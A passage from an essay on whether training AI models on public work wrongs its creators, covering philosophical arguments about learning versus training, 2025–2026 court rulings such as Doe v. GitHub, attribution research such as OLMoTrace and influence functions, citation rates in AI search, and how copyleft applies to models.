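Goetze concedes that royalties wouldn't cure the unfairness he describes, since artists would still lose work to AI. They would lose just as much if a company had trained an equally good model only on pictures it had paid for, so the loss of work can't be what makes unpaid training theft.

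Shoemaker's *Is AI art theft?* (2024) centres on this separation. Shoemaker imagines David Davidson, a digital artist who lives on commissions and discovers that fans are generating pictures in his style. Davidson can complain that he is losing business, that the AI company is profiting from a style and an audience he built, and that he has lost control over what pictures in his style depict.

Shoemaker compares artists' lost business to what happened to weavers when power looms arrived. In Shoemaker's view, the loss may be unjust, but copyright isn't meant to protect workers from new machines, and artists don't deserve such protection more than weavers did.

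Davidson's complaint that the company is profiting from his work would hold only if he had something like a patent, which lets an inventor stop others from using an invention at all. Inventors can get a patent only for something new, useful and not obvious, while artists get copyright automatically, so it makes sense that copyright covers copying rather than every use. If Davidson could charge everyone who learned from his pictures, he would also have to pay the artists he learned from, and struggling artists would probably pay large media companies far more than they received. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) warns against assuming that because something is valuable, somebody must have a property right in it, which it calls the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy.

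On control, Shoemaker considers Immanuel Kant's view that an unauthorised publisher wrongs an author by making him speak to the public without his consent. But training a model doesn't show Davidson's pictures to any audience. A right to control his style would also stop human artists from imitating him.

Much of this depends on Shoemaker's claim that a model contains no copies. Suppose a visitor to the Louvre fills a journal with general observations about the sculptures' heights, materials and curves, and sells it to a sculptor. Nobody would call the journal a copy of any sculpture. The comparison works well for most of what a model learns, such as that "import numpy as" usually precedes "np", but poorly for passages that a model can reproduce word for word. It also leaves out that an AI company downloads whole works before training and may strip out their notices, while the visitor only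 looked at the sculptures. The legal scholar Bracha argues that copying strictly for training doesn't infringe copyright, because nobody consumes the copies for their expression. Even if he is right, programmers can object to a company removing their names.

Shoemaker also rejects a narrower right covering only AI training. Shoemaker thinks such a right would be arbitrary, except as protection from economic disruption, because human artists use earlier art in a similar way. That reasoning seems hasty, because people often accept something on a small scale that they would object to on a large one. Many people who don't mind a neighbour noticing when they leave for work would object to a company's cameras recording when everyone in town does. A rule against the cameras wouldn't be arbitrary just because neighbours can notice the same thing.

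Shoemaker is closer to Goetze than their conclusions about theft suggest. Shoemaker compares human artists to native plants, which compete with one another but also maintain the soil they grow in, and AI art to an invasive species that could crowd them out. Shoemaker recommends much more public funding for the arts instead of stronger copyright.

Shoemaker shows at most that training isn't like theft and that copyright shouldn't forbid it. This leaves open whether training breaks an implicit social contract with people who released their work freely. A scientist who uses a CC0 dataset without citing it hasn't stolen anything either, but she has broken a norm of her profession. Davidson's troubles also differ from those of a programmer who publishes a date library, because he sells pictures, while she gives her code to everyone, including her competitors.

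### Cameras in a gallery

In *The Right to restrict AI training* (2026), James McIntyre looks for a rule that would limit AI training without limiting human learning. Bozenhard summarises two arguments from that paper in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026).

McIntyre supposes that creators have strong, patent-like rights over their work, though he doubts that they do. Human learners could still use the work, because their freedom of thought usually outweighs those rights. A model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so the creator's rights would still apply to training. But people use models to help them think. a16z argues that limits on training could stop someone from asking a model to summarise an article she is allowed to read. The firm has money at stake, but it is right that the freedom of a model's users matters even if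 the model has none.

McIntyre prefers an argument about galleries. A gallery may let visitors look at its paintings but forbid photographs. Similarly, he argues, the owner of a website may let people read it but forbid crawlers that collect text for AI training. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of learning, just as a gallery can ban cameras without explaining how a camera differs from an eye. It also gives crawler operators a moral reason to obey robots.txt, even where ignoring it breaks no law.

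Bozenhard objects that the argument protects owners of galleries and websites, who are often not the creators. McIntyre thinks creators can negotiate with these owners, but most artists need a famous gallery far more than it needs them. Instagram is worse, because its owner, Meta, trains its own models on public posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. An illustrator who leaves Instagram loses her audience there.

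The gallery argument works well for a blogger who runs her own site and has posted a clear request. It works less well for one who posted in 2010, when she had no standard way to forbid training while allowing search engines. If a gallery bans cameras today, people who took photographs there ten years ago didn't break its rule.

The gallery analogy hardly works for open-source code. The MIT licence lets anyone copy the date library and publish it elsewhere, so its author is like a gallery that gives every visitor a print to take home. She could block crawlers from her own site, but she has already allowed other people to host copies that crawlers can reach. She can still ask people to keep her name on those copies, but that comes from her licence, not from owning a website.

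### Someone to answer for it

Bozenhard's own proposal rests on a difference between people and machines. People have what he calls "inspirational responsibility" for how they use other creators' work. This is partly a moral responsibility to give credit and respect other creators' contributions, and partly an aesthetic one to do something worthwhile with what they borrow. We can blame a plagiarist and praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*. We can also ask creators to explain why they used a source as they did.

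Bozenhard argues that models can't bear this responsibility because they aren't persons. It makes no sense to blame a model for learning from a book of misogynistic jokes, though we might ask a person why she was reading it. If creators stopped holding one another responsible, he thinks, they would care less about credit, originality and trust. He sees this as a reason to restrict model training but not human learning.

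Sharing communities relied partly on reputation to encourage people to give credit. If someone copied an answer on Stack Overflow and claimed it as their own, moderators could delete the copy, and other members could think less of whoever posted it. A programmer who learned from a library might thank its author, and others could notice if she never thanked anyone. A model has no reputation to lose, so these pressures don't affect it.

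But the company that trains a model does have a reputation, and its employees can give reasons. They chose the data and decided whether to keep the notices. Bozenhard considers this reply and worries that responsibility may be spread among too many people. That is a practical difficulty, but it doesn't mean nobody is responsible. If an engineer removes a programmer's name and a manager approves it, the programmer can reasonably hold the company responsible for both decisions.

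Bozenhard also needs to explain why a machine's lack of responsibility justifies restricting it. Search engines and cameras can't answer for what they do either, and we mostly allow people to use them and hold the users responsible. He acknowledges that he hasn't yet worked out what kind of property right his idea could support. The idea seems more useful as a reason for companies to disclose their training data, since outsiders can't ask anyone to justify a choice they don't know about.

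His moral point fits open-source software better than his aesthetic one does. Programmers are usually delighted when someone reuses a dull, reliable function without improving it, but they still expect that person to keep the notice.

### Where learning and training differ

Models can train on far more text than a person could ever read. Someone who read eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 300,000 years to get through FineWeb's 18.5 trillion tokens. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* gives AI's ability to process so much material as a reason for creating a new right over training. But scale also weakens each author's claim, because the more works a company uses, the less it usually depends on any one of them. A beginner who learned to bake from a single essay may owe its author more than a company that trained on that essay among a billion pages.

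Speed matters because human learning was slow enough for communities to benefit from it, though learning fast doesn't seem wrong in itself, since nobody objects to a fast reader. Some people who came to Stack Overflow with beginners' questions later answered other people's, and some users of open-source libraries became maintainers. Shoemaker makes a similar point about artists, whose new works become material for others. A model can give thousands of beginners an answer without any of them joining the community that supplied it. However, many human learners never contributed either, and an AI company could give something back in other ways.

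Memorisation is a smaller difference between models and people than it first appears. People memorise songs, but that doesn't entitle them to publish the words as their own. The same standard can apply to a model. If it reproduces a long function from the date library without the notice, its makers can't excuse the omission by saying that people learn from code too, because a person who typed it out from memory ought to keep the notice. One real difference is that a person often knows when she is reciting, while someone using a model may not know that its answer closely matches an existing work. The analogy helps companies most when the model uses a general technique that appears in thousands of libraries.

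Learning from someone's work isn't wrong just because the learner then competes with them, or every apprentice who opened a shop would have wronged their teacher. But AI competes on very different terms. The legal scholar Catanzaro argues that as the cost of producing automated work falls towards zero, it becomes a perfect substitute for human art in the market. This matters a great deal to an illustrator who sells commissions, but much less to programmers who chose open-source licences, because those licences allow businesses to use their code to compete with them. The maintainer of a free library may lose visitors or sponsors, but not sales, since she doesn't sell the library.

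The biggest difference may be who owns the result. Someone who learns to write date-reading code can take the skill to a new job or teach it to a friend, but neither she nor her employer can turn her mind into property or copy it onto ten thousand servers. A company can do both with a model trained on public work, while keeping its parameters secret and charging for access.

But people also sell things they make from what they have learned. A programmer can study dozens of MIT-licensed libraries, write a closed commercial program and owe the libraries' developers nothing more. So people who chose permissive licences have a weak complaint when a company owns a model trained on their code. The complaint is much stronger for the developers of GNU Readline, who released their code so that programs built on it would stay free. They also expected people to learn from Readline, but a model that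 a company can own and rent out is very different from a programmer who has learned from the code.

### The analogy in court

In June 2025, two judges in the same federal court in California reached opposite views of the analogy within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors had sued over the training of Anthropic's Claude models, and Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He thought their complaint about competing works was no different from objecting that schools teach children to write well. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that he also allowed Anthropic to make digital copies of books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated ones. So even though he compared training to learning, he didn't think this gave Anthropic a right to take books from pirate sites. BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* reports that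 the parties settled shortly afterwards.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He still ruled for Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the training highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books, and the authors had offered no evidence that it harmed their market. In June 2026, the authors asked his permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026).

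The first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the developer in September 2026, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, taking many of the questions from summaries by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the summaries for a very similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. A law student could also learn from the summaries and later start a rival service without copying thousands of them.

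Ross's system didn't generate new text, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the ruling should worry chatbot makers, as he explains in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

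The next major ruling may come in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. In November 2026, *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, called them the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the issue. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the legal scholar Sag (2026) told the court that individual rights are poorly suited to the speculative, collective harm of a market flooded with AI-made work. His point resembles the problem with scale, because it is hard to turn a harm to creators as a group into an obligation to any one of them. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that a robust market in licences for AI training already exists, and that courts can count harm to that market.

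A regional court in Munich took a different approach in November 2025, in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of well-known German songs, since simple prompts could make the models reproduce them largely intact. It held that storing the lyrics in a model's parameters was itself copying, and that the European exception for automated analysis didn't cover it. The ruling was open to appeal and concerned memorised lyrics rather than everything a model learns, but it contradicts the claim that a model never contains copies.

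Most of these cases concern commercial books, songs and legal summaries. Programmers have also sued, in *Doe v. GitHub*, but that case is largely about copyright notices and licence terms, not whether machines learn as people do.

A fair-use ruling decides whether a company needed permission for a particular use under US copyright law, and so whether the licence's conditions applied to that use. It doesn't establish what programmers and bloggers expected when they released their work. Judges consider a use's purpose and its effect on the market, so a novelist who sells books may find it easier to show harm than an author who charges nothing. That author's difficulty in showing harm doesn't determine whether anyone should have respected her request for credit.

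A company can also lose in court without breaking any understanding about sharing. Thomson Reuters sells access to Westlaw and never released its editors' summaries for others to build on. It won its case against Ross because Ross had copied the summaries to compete with it.

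## Can authors still be credited once a model has learned from their work?

When people released their work, they asked for credit more often than anything else, and it is usually easy to give. A programmer who copies a function from a date library can paste the author's notice above it in a few seconds. A company that trains a model on the library has no obvious place to put the author's name. It would be harsh to blame AI companies for not crediting authors if training made that impossible, though authors could still object that the companies chose to build such systems. Companies have much less of an excuse if giving credit is possible but inconvenient.

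### Where the names go

Authors' names can be lost before training starts, because some developers strip licence headers when they clean their data. A developer could still keep this information in a separate table that links each file to its notice.

Training makes authors hard to credit even if a developer leaves every copyright notice in the data. The model learns to predict the notices like any other text. Each batch of text adjusts the same parameters, and nobody records which file caused which adjustment. The model may learn that code files tend to begin with a copyright notice, and may even write one, but the name in it will be whatever name is probable there. That isn't good evidence of where the code that follows came from.

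Developers usually still have the data they trained a model on. Researchers have tried searching it for the words in a model's answer, and estimating which documents changed the model's behaviour. Some developers avoid having to trace answers back to training data by building systems that look up documents before they answer.

### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models and lets people search it for passages that match a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search works. An entry begins at every position in the training data and runs on from there, and all the entries are sorted like words in a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the software finds where it belongs in the list. If the whole phrase doesn't occur in the data, one of the neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening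 with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match.

OLMoTrace does this from every starting point in an answer at once and keeps the longest matches that don't run past the end of a sentence or line. Many of these are common phrases, so it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every twenty tokens in the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well they fit the whole conversation.

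The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. In a test on 98 conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds for an answer of about 458 tokens, using one machine with 40 terabytes of disk space. That is a modest expense for a company that can afford to train a large model. The search also requires the complete training data, which is harder to get. A company could run it for its own model, but an author outside the company can't.

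A match also doesn't prove that the model got the words from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. Many are only loosely relevant. An AI judge gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Estimating a document's influence

A document can shape an answer without sharing a sentence with it. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, offer a way to estimate this. They address a hypothetical question: if training had given one document slightly more weight, how would that have changed the model's ability to predict a particular output? Retraining the model would answer this directly, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for each of several billion documents. The formula estimates the answer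 from the finished model instead:

I(z, y) = −∇L(y, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- I(z, y) is the influence of z, a training document, on y, the output whose sources we want to find.
- θ (theta) is the full list of the model's parameters.
- L(y, θ) is the loss on the output, a number that is lower when the model considers the output more probable. L(z, θ) is the same for the training document.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if someone increased each parameter slightly.
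- H is the Hessian, a grid with one row and one column for each parameter. It describes how the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that grid. It converts the document's push on the parameters into an estimate of how far they would move, given the pull of the rest of the training data.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that we can multiply it entry by entry with another column and add up the results.

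The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. In a model with only one parameter, if the gradient is 2 for the output and 3 for the document, and H is 6, the influence is −(2 × 3)/6, or −1. A negative influence means that giving the document more weight would have reduced the loss on the output, making the output more probable. To estimate the effect of deleting the document, we reverse the sign and divide by the number of training documents. With 1,000 documents, deleting this one would raise the loss on the output by about 0.001.

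This takes a great deal of computation for real models. For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also have to compute a gradient for every document they want to score. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for training data with trillions of tokens.

Even on small models, the results are hard to check. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applied influence functions to a language model with 67 million parameters. To validate the influence scores, the researchers trained 270 models with different groups of data removed, which would have been impractical at a larger scale. They still caution that the scores don't predict how much retraining would change the model.

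Methods of estimating influence can also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. If payment or public credit depended on these results, companies and authors would both be tempted to do so.

### Forty lines and a habit

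Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a function that reads dates in several national formats. The assistant reproduces a forty-line function from the date library word for word, without the notice. A company that has indexed its training data can find the source. OLMoTrace would show a series of matches, because its matches can't cross line breaks, but a search of its index could also find all forty lines as one string.

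The search might return the library and sixty other projects that had copied the function, some without the author's name. The company would have to find out where the function came from, perhaps by comparing dates and the notices that remain, which takes some work but is feasible. The assistant could then show her notice beside the code, as a programmer who copied it by hand would be expected to do.

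Crediting authors gets harder if the coding assistant renames variables. In preliminary tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a rival method by roughly 30 to 45 percentage points on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short ones, which also appear in many unrelated files. To give credit reliably, a company would need to search for similar code as well as identical code.

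Suppose the assistant starts another program with `with open(path) as f:`, a common way to open a file in Python that also ensures the file gets closed. The model learned this habit from thousands of files. An exact search would find the line in far too many places to identify anyone. OLMoTrace would probably discard the match as too ordinary. If it kept the match, it would pick ten documents at random, and crediting their programmers would arguably be worse than crediting nobody.

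Influence functions don't help either. If the developer deleted one of those files, the model would still learn the same habit from the others, so each file's influence would be close to zero even though together the files account for the habit. The study of the 67-million-parameter model lists this kind of redundancy among the method's limitations.

This habit has no author, so better software couldn't find one. Programmers also never expected credit for it, so an AI company doesn't break the norm of giving credit by naming no one.

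The difficult cases lie between these two. For example, only four projects might handle a rare calendar problem in a particular way, and a model might use their technique in code that shares no text with theirs. A considerate programmer might mention one of the projects in a comment. But a text search would find no match, and an influence estimate might be too rough to trust. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes crediting the sources of a model's output as "still largely unsolved" and notes that text matching may work for some facts, but not for a writer's style.

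Wührl and colleagues also point out that the right kind of credit depends on what creators want. A company could pay creators under a blanket licence without tracing each answer to its sources, but a writer who wants to become known as an expert needs people to see her name next to her ideas. A company could also acknowledge the date library's author by publishing a list of every project in its training data, but her name in a list of several million would bring her very few users.

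### Citing pages when answering

Retrieval makes it much easier to credit authors. The system fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, so the developer can record which pages were fetched and link to them.

Hardinges and Bejan (2026), in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, reject the argument that missing credit is an inevitable result of how AI works. They think AI systems can credit the sources they use, "not perfectly, and not always, but enough and improving". Their main reason for optimism is that many current chatbots can look things up, whereas early ones relied entirely on what their models had learned in training. Creative Commons published the essay in July 2026, four months after its own brief on why crediting sources in AI answers is so difficult.

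Their examples show that developers can do this in different ways. Anthropic's Claude divides the material it retrieves into numbered chunks and can link statements in its answer to the chunks that support them. An optional feature copies quotations directly from the source, so they are guaranteed to match. Pleias, a company that trains small models on openly licensed and public-domain data, has models that write the answer and the supporting quotation together. This is more flexible, but the quotation may not match the source exactly. Hardinges and Bejan concede that most systems are less systematic, and that even those that cite sources often don't give all the details Creative Commons recommends, which are the title, author, source and licence.

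The essay uses "attribution" for any practice that connects an output with the sources of data used to create it, and explicitly does not mean a licence condition by it. This broad definition makes its conclusion easier to defend, but less useful to the date library's author. With retrieval, a system can credit the page it fetched, but this doesn't credit the people whose work taught the model to write code or English. If an assistant writes the date function from what it learned in training, there is no fetched page to cite.

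### How often do search systems give credit?

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI systems credit the pages they look up. The study was done for the AI Disclosures Project, part of the Social Science Research Council in the United States. It used data from LMArena, a website where people put the same question to two AI systems and compare the answers. After cleaning, the dataset had 13,929 answers to about 7,000 questions from March and April 2025, produced by 11 search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

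For each answer, they calculated an "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages the system visited minus the number it cited. They counted every page in the system's search log as relevant, assuming the company had already filtered out irrelevant ones. They ignored citations that led nowhere or didn't match the log.

| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers studied | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
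| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visit in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Across all the models, 29.9% of answers (4,170) cited nothing, based on adding up the table in the study. Hardinges and Bejan give the figure as "more than 30%".

That figure combines two kinds of failure. In 2,179 of those answers, the log recorded no page visits, so the system had either relied on its training or not disclosed its search. In the other 1,991, about 14% of all answers, the system had read at least one page but credited none. Those are the clearest lapses, because the company had a list of sources and didn't show it.

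The gap also needs careful reading, because an answer that a model writes entirely from its training has a gap of zero even though it may derive entirely from other people's work. GPT-4o's median gap was zero too, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs left out pages that the model had read and not cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations didn't appear in its logs, which suggests that the logs were incomplete.

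The differences between systems are better evidence that companies could do more. When answering the same question, systems gave between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations for each extra page they visited. Strauss and colleagues conclude that design choices, rather than technical limits, explain how much credit a system gives, which seems right, at least for retrieved pages. But these models all date from spring 2025 and companies have since replaced them, so the figures may not describe current systems.

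Strauss and colleagues didn't test whether the cited pages supported the answers, but *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) did, for 14 models that write research reports. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, and the strongest models usually linked to a page on the right topic. But the page may fail to support the specific claim nearly half the time, and an author might prefer no credit to being cited for something she never said.

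### Doe v. GitHub

Programmers have also asked American courts to protect credit. GitHub and OpenAI launched the coding assistant Copilot in June 2021, after training it on billions of lines of public code. In 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, and asked to represent other programmers in the same position. Their claims included fraud and unjust enrichment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that they did not allege that Copilot's code infringed their copyright (EFF, 2025).

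Their main claim relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. The section forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. It also forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone removed this information without permission. Either act breaks the law only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it will help to cause or hide copyright infringement.

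The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The programmers then revised their complaint to make eight claims, listed in the trial court's opinion in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). Tigar permanently dismissed several of the state-law claims because they essentially repeated rights that copyright already covers. Barry Sookman (2024), a lawyer who writes about technology, explains that Tigar also dismissed the DMCA claims because Copilot's output wasn't identical to the programmers' code, but let the programmers revise those claims.

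They did, and in June 2024 he dismissed the DMCA claims for good. The new complaint described code that differed only trivially from theirs, but he thought the law required identical copies. That September he let them appeal the question before the rest of the case had finished. According to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024), this was one of the first AI questions a US trial court had sent to an appeals court this way. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in December to hear it.

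In *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025), the programmers argued that the companies had copied whole files, removed the notices, and built a product that regularly reproduced the code without those notices. They added that the DMCA does not mention identical copies, and that requiring them would let anyone remove names freely by making "just one cosmetic change". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists a supporting brief from groups representing authors, book publishers and news publishers.

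The companies replied that they didn't need an identical-copy rule to win. They argued that a violation requires someone to remove a notice from an existing work, and that producing similar code without a notice isn't removal. They also argued that the programmers hadn't shown a real injury. EFF supported them, warning that the programmers' reading would create a "freestanding right of attribution" that could make even people who had nothing to do with AI liable.

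At the February 2026 hearing, the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, said the companies had stripped the notices from the code and trained their programs to ignore or remove them. According to Courthouse News, Judge Eric Miller told him that the programmers still had to show a realistic chance that Copilot would reproduce their own code without credit.

The court ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote that attribution is one of the most common conditions of open-source licences. The court also accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But it held that Copilot does not remove notices from copies of existing works but creates new works "that never contained that information". CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting the companies, says in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the opinion requires facts showing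 that someone removed or altered a notice, not just that a similar work lacks one. CCIA acknowledges that close similarity can still be evidence of removal.

The distinction makes sense for a law against removing notices, but it makes little difference to the date library's author. An engineer who deletes her notice and posts the file has removed it, but on the court's reasoning, nobody has removed anything when Copilot writes out her function without the notice. In both cases a stranger gets her code without her name. Programmers who expect credit for copied code have no obvious reason to treat the two cases differently.

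Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on EFF's behalf as a win for programmers and internet users. EFF still has a good reason to resist a broad reading, because a law that punished every missing name could catch a person who wrote a similar function independently. That risk justifies caution about lawsuits, but it doesn't excuse an AI company for ignoring a match it could easily find.

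Bersh (2026), writing in the *Stanford Law Review* before the ruling, proposed a compromise for language models. Courts would allow claims under section 1202 only when an output exactly matches the training data, because the removal is then clear and companies have the technical means to avoid it. The rule would cover the forty-line function but not the habit of opening files in a certain way. This coverage roughly matches what existing tools can trace. But changing a single variable name would take the function outside the rule, which is the weakness the programmers had identified.

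The appeals court didn't consider the programmers' other theory, that the companies broke the law by removing notices from the training data, because it held that the programmers had forfeited this argument. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they hadn't made it clear enough to the court that they wanted to pursue it. This theory looks stronger, because a developer who strips headers from downloaded files removes notices from existing copies. The programmers would still have had to show that the companies knew, or should have known, that removing the notices would help someone infringe copyright, which would be harder wherever training counts as fair use.

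The next day, another AI company, Anthropic, cited the ruling in its defense against music publishers who accuse it of removing copyright information from song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports its bid* (2026).

Two claims for breach of contract had also survived Tigar's rulings, one over the companies' alleged breach of open-source licences and the other over the sale of licensed code. According to a reader's comment on LWN, OpenAI wanted the licence claim dismissed, arguing that the programmers should have sued for copyright infringement instead, but Tigar let them choose. The appeal was only about the DMCA, so it left both contract claims undecided. The licence claim is closer to the programmers' real grievance, because it concerns whether the companies accepted code on a condition and then ignored it. But it relies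 on a written request for credit, so even if it succeeds, it won't help an essayist who never attached a licence.

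## Do share-alike licences still work when models learn from the code?

The GPL requires people who pass on modified versions of a program to share the source code. This is the clearest duty of reciprocity that programmers have put in writing. If companies can train models on GPL code and share nothing back, either the licence doesn't cover training or they have found a way around it.

### What triggers the duty to share

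Under the GPL, a company that improves GNU Readline has to share its code only if it gives someone else a copy. Version 2 of the licence applies this duty to any work that people distribute or publish and that "in whole or in part contains or is derived from the Program". Version 3 applies it to works that copy or adapt the original "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", so the duty extends no further than copyright does.

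Copyleft applies only when someone distributes a work that copyright law treats as based on the original. An AI developer might do this with the copy it trains on, the model's parameters, or the code the model writes.

### The copy used for training

Before training a model on Readline, a developer downloads and stores the code. Copyright normally restricts copying, but the GPL lets anyone make copies and doesn't require them to share the ones they keep private. So even if courts decide that training isn't fair use, a company that never passed its training data to anyone could still argue that the GPL allowed the copying.

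TechnoLlama's *Creative Commons and AI training* points out that Creative Commons conditions don't apply to every use. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) goes further and concludes that the licences expressly allow training unless another term restricts it.

Share-alike licences do apply to code copied into published datasets. According to *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023), several early code models trained on The Pile, a collection that included copyleft code from GitHub, and only one model's developers had tried to leave such code out. Anyone who distributes a dataset containing the GPL-licensed library Readline is also distributing Readline, so they have to keep its licence with it. That duty covers only Readline's own files, because under the GPL, putting a program in a collection with independent works doesn't bring those works under the licence.

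### The model's parameters

Copyleft would have the most effect if it covered a model's parameters, because a company that distributed the model would then have to share it on open terms. *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (Kühn, 2022) presents the view of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit that defends copyleft, that a trained model is probably a "work based on" the code it learned from. (Kühn is the Bradley Kuhn who had complained that the GPL was too permissive for web services.) *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) likewise warns developers that a strong copyleft licence could arguably require them to share the model, the training code and any new data.

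An extreme example makes this plausible. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, describes a tiny model, with five million parameters, that memorised the 1994 Linux kernel and prints it out. The kernel is under the GPL, but the model's creator published the parameters under the MIT licence to make a point. This clearly doesn't free the kernel from the GPL, since the parameters work much like a compressed file. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it held that OpenAI had copied song lyrics by storing them in a model's parameters.

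A general-purpose model also contains much that nobody owns, such as the convention of writing "np" after "import numpy as". As of December 2025, no court had held that training on GPL code puts the model under the GPL, according to Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025). The 2026 appeal in *Doe v. GitHub* was about missing notices, so it didn't settle that question.

If a court did accept the argument, forty memorised lines of Readline could put an entire model under the GPL's third version, just as including forty lines in a program puts the whole program under the GPL. If the model had also memorised part of the Linux kernel, which is available only under the second version, no single licence would satisfy both. The company couldn't legally distribute the model, and Readline's developers would still have nothing they could use.

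Many commercial models also never leave their companies' servers, and customers just send questions and receive answers. An ordinary GPL claim would therefore apply to developers who let people download their models' parameters, but not to competitors who keep theirs secret. The Affero GPL, which was written in response to this kind of arrangement, might apply to those competitors, but only if authors chose it for their code.

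### The code that comes out

Copyleft works best on a model's output. If a coding assistant reproduces a long passage of Readline and a business ships it in a product, the business has the same duty to share as if an employee had copied the passage by hand. Kühn reported that users had already made Copilot produce a substantial amount of GPL code and then suggest a licence without copyleft. GitHub had acknowledged that the text of the GPL came up more than 700,000 times during Copilot's training.

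But this duty falls on the assistant's user, who may not know where the code came from. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, had said that the output belongs to whoever operates the tool. Kühn thought this falsely reassured users, who could identify copied code only by luck or educated guesses, and he advised anyone who wanted to avoid infringement to avoid Copilot. The company that trained the model can check much more easily, and it arguably passes on a copy itself when it sends copied code to the user.

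Copyleft doesn't apply when a model writes its own line editor from common techniques, because copyright protects particular code and not the ideas in it. A programmer who has studied Readline may also write one this way.

AI-written code also creates a problem for people who want to use copyleft themselves. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that only a natural person can be an author under copyright law, although the UK and Ireland are exceptions. Someone who has a model write a whole program and contributes little to it may have no copyright, and so be unable to use the GPL to stop a company from making the program proprietary.

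### What copyleft's defenders want

Kühn objected to a company training on copyleft code, keeping the model closed, and declaring that it owed nothing. He didn't object to coding assistants as such. He imagined everyone being able to copy and retrain the models, with copyleft covering the models, their training data and their output.

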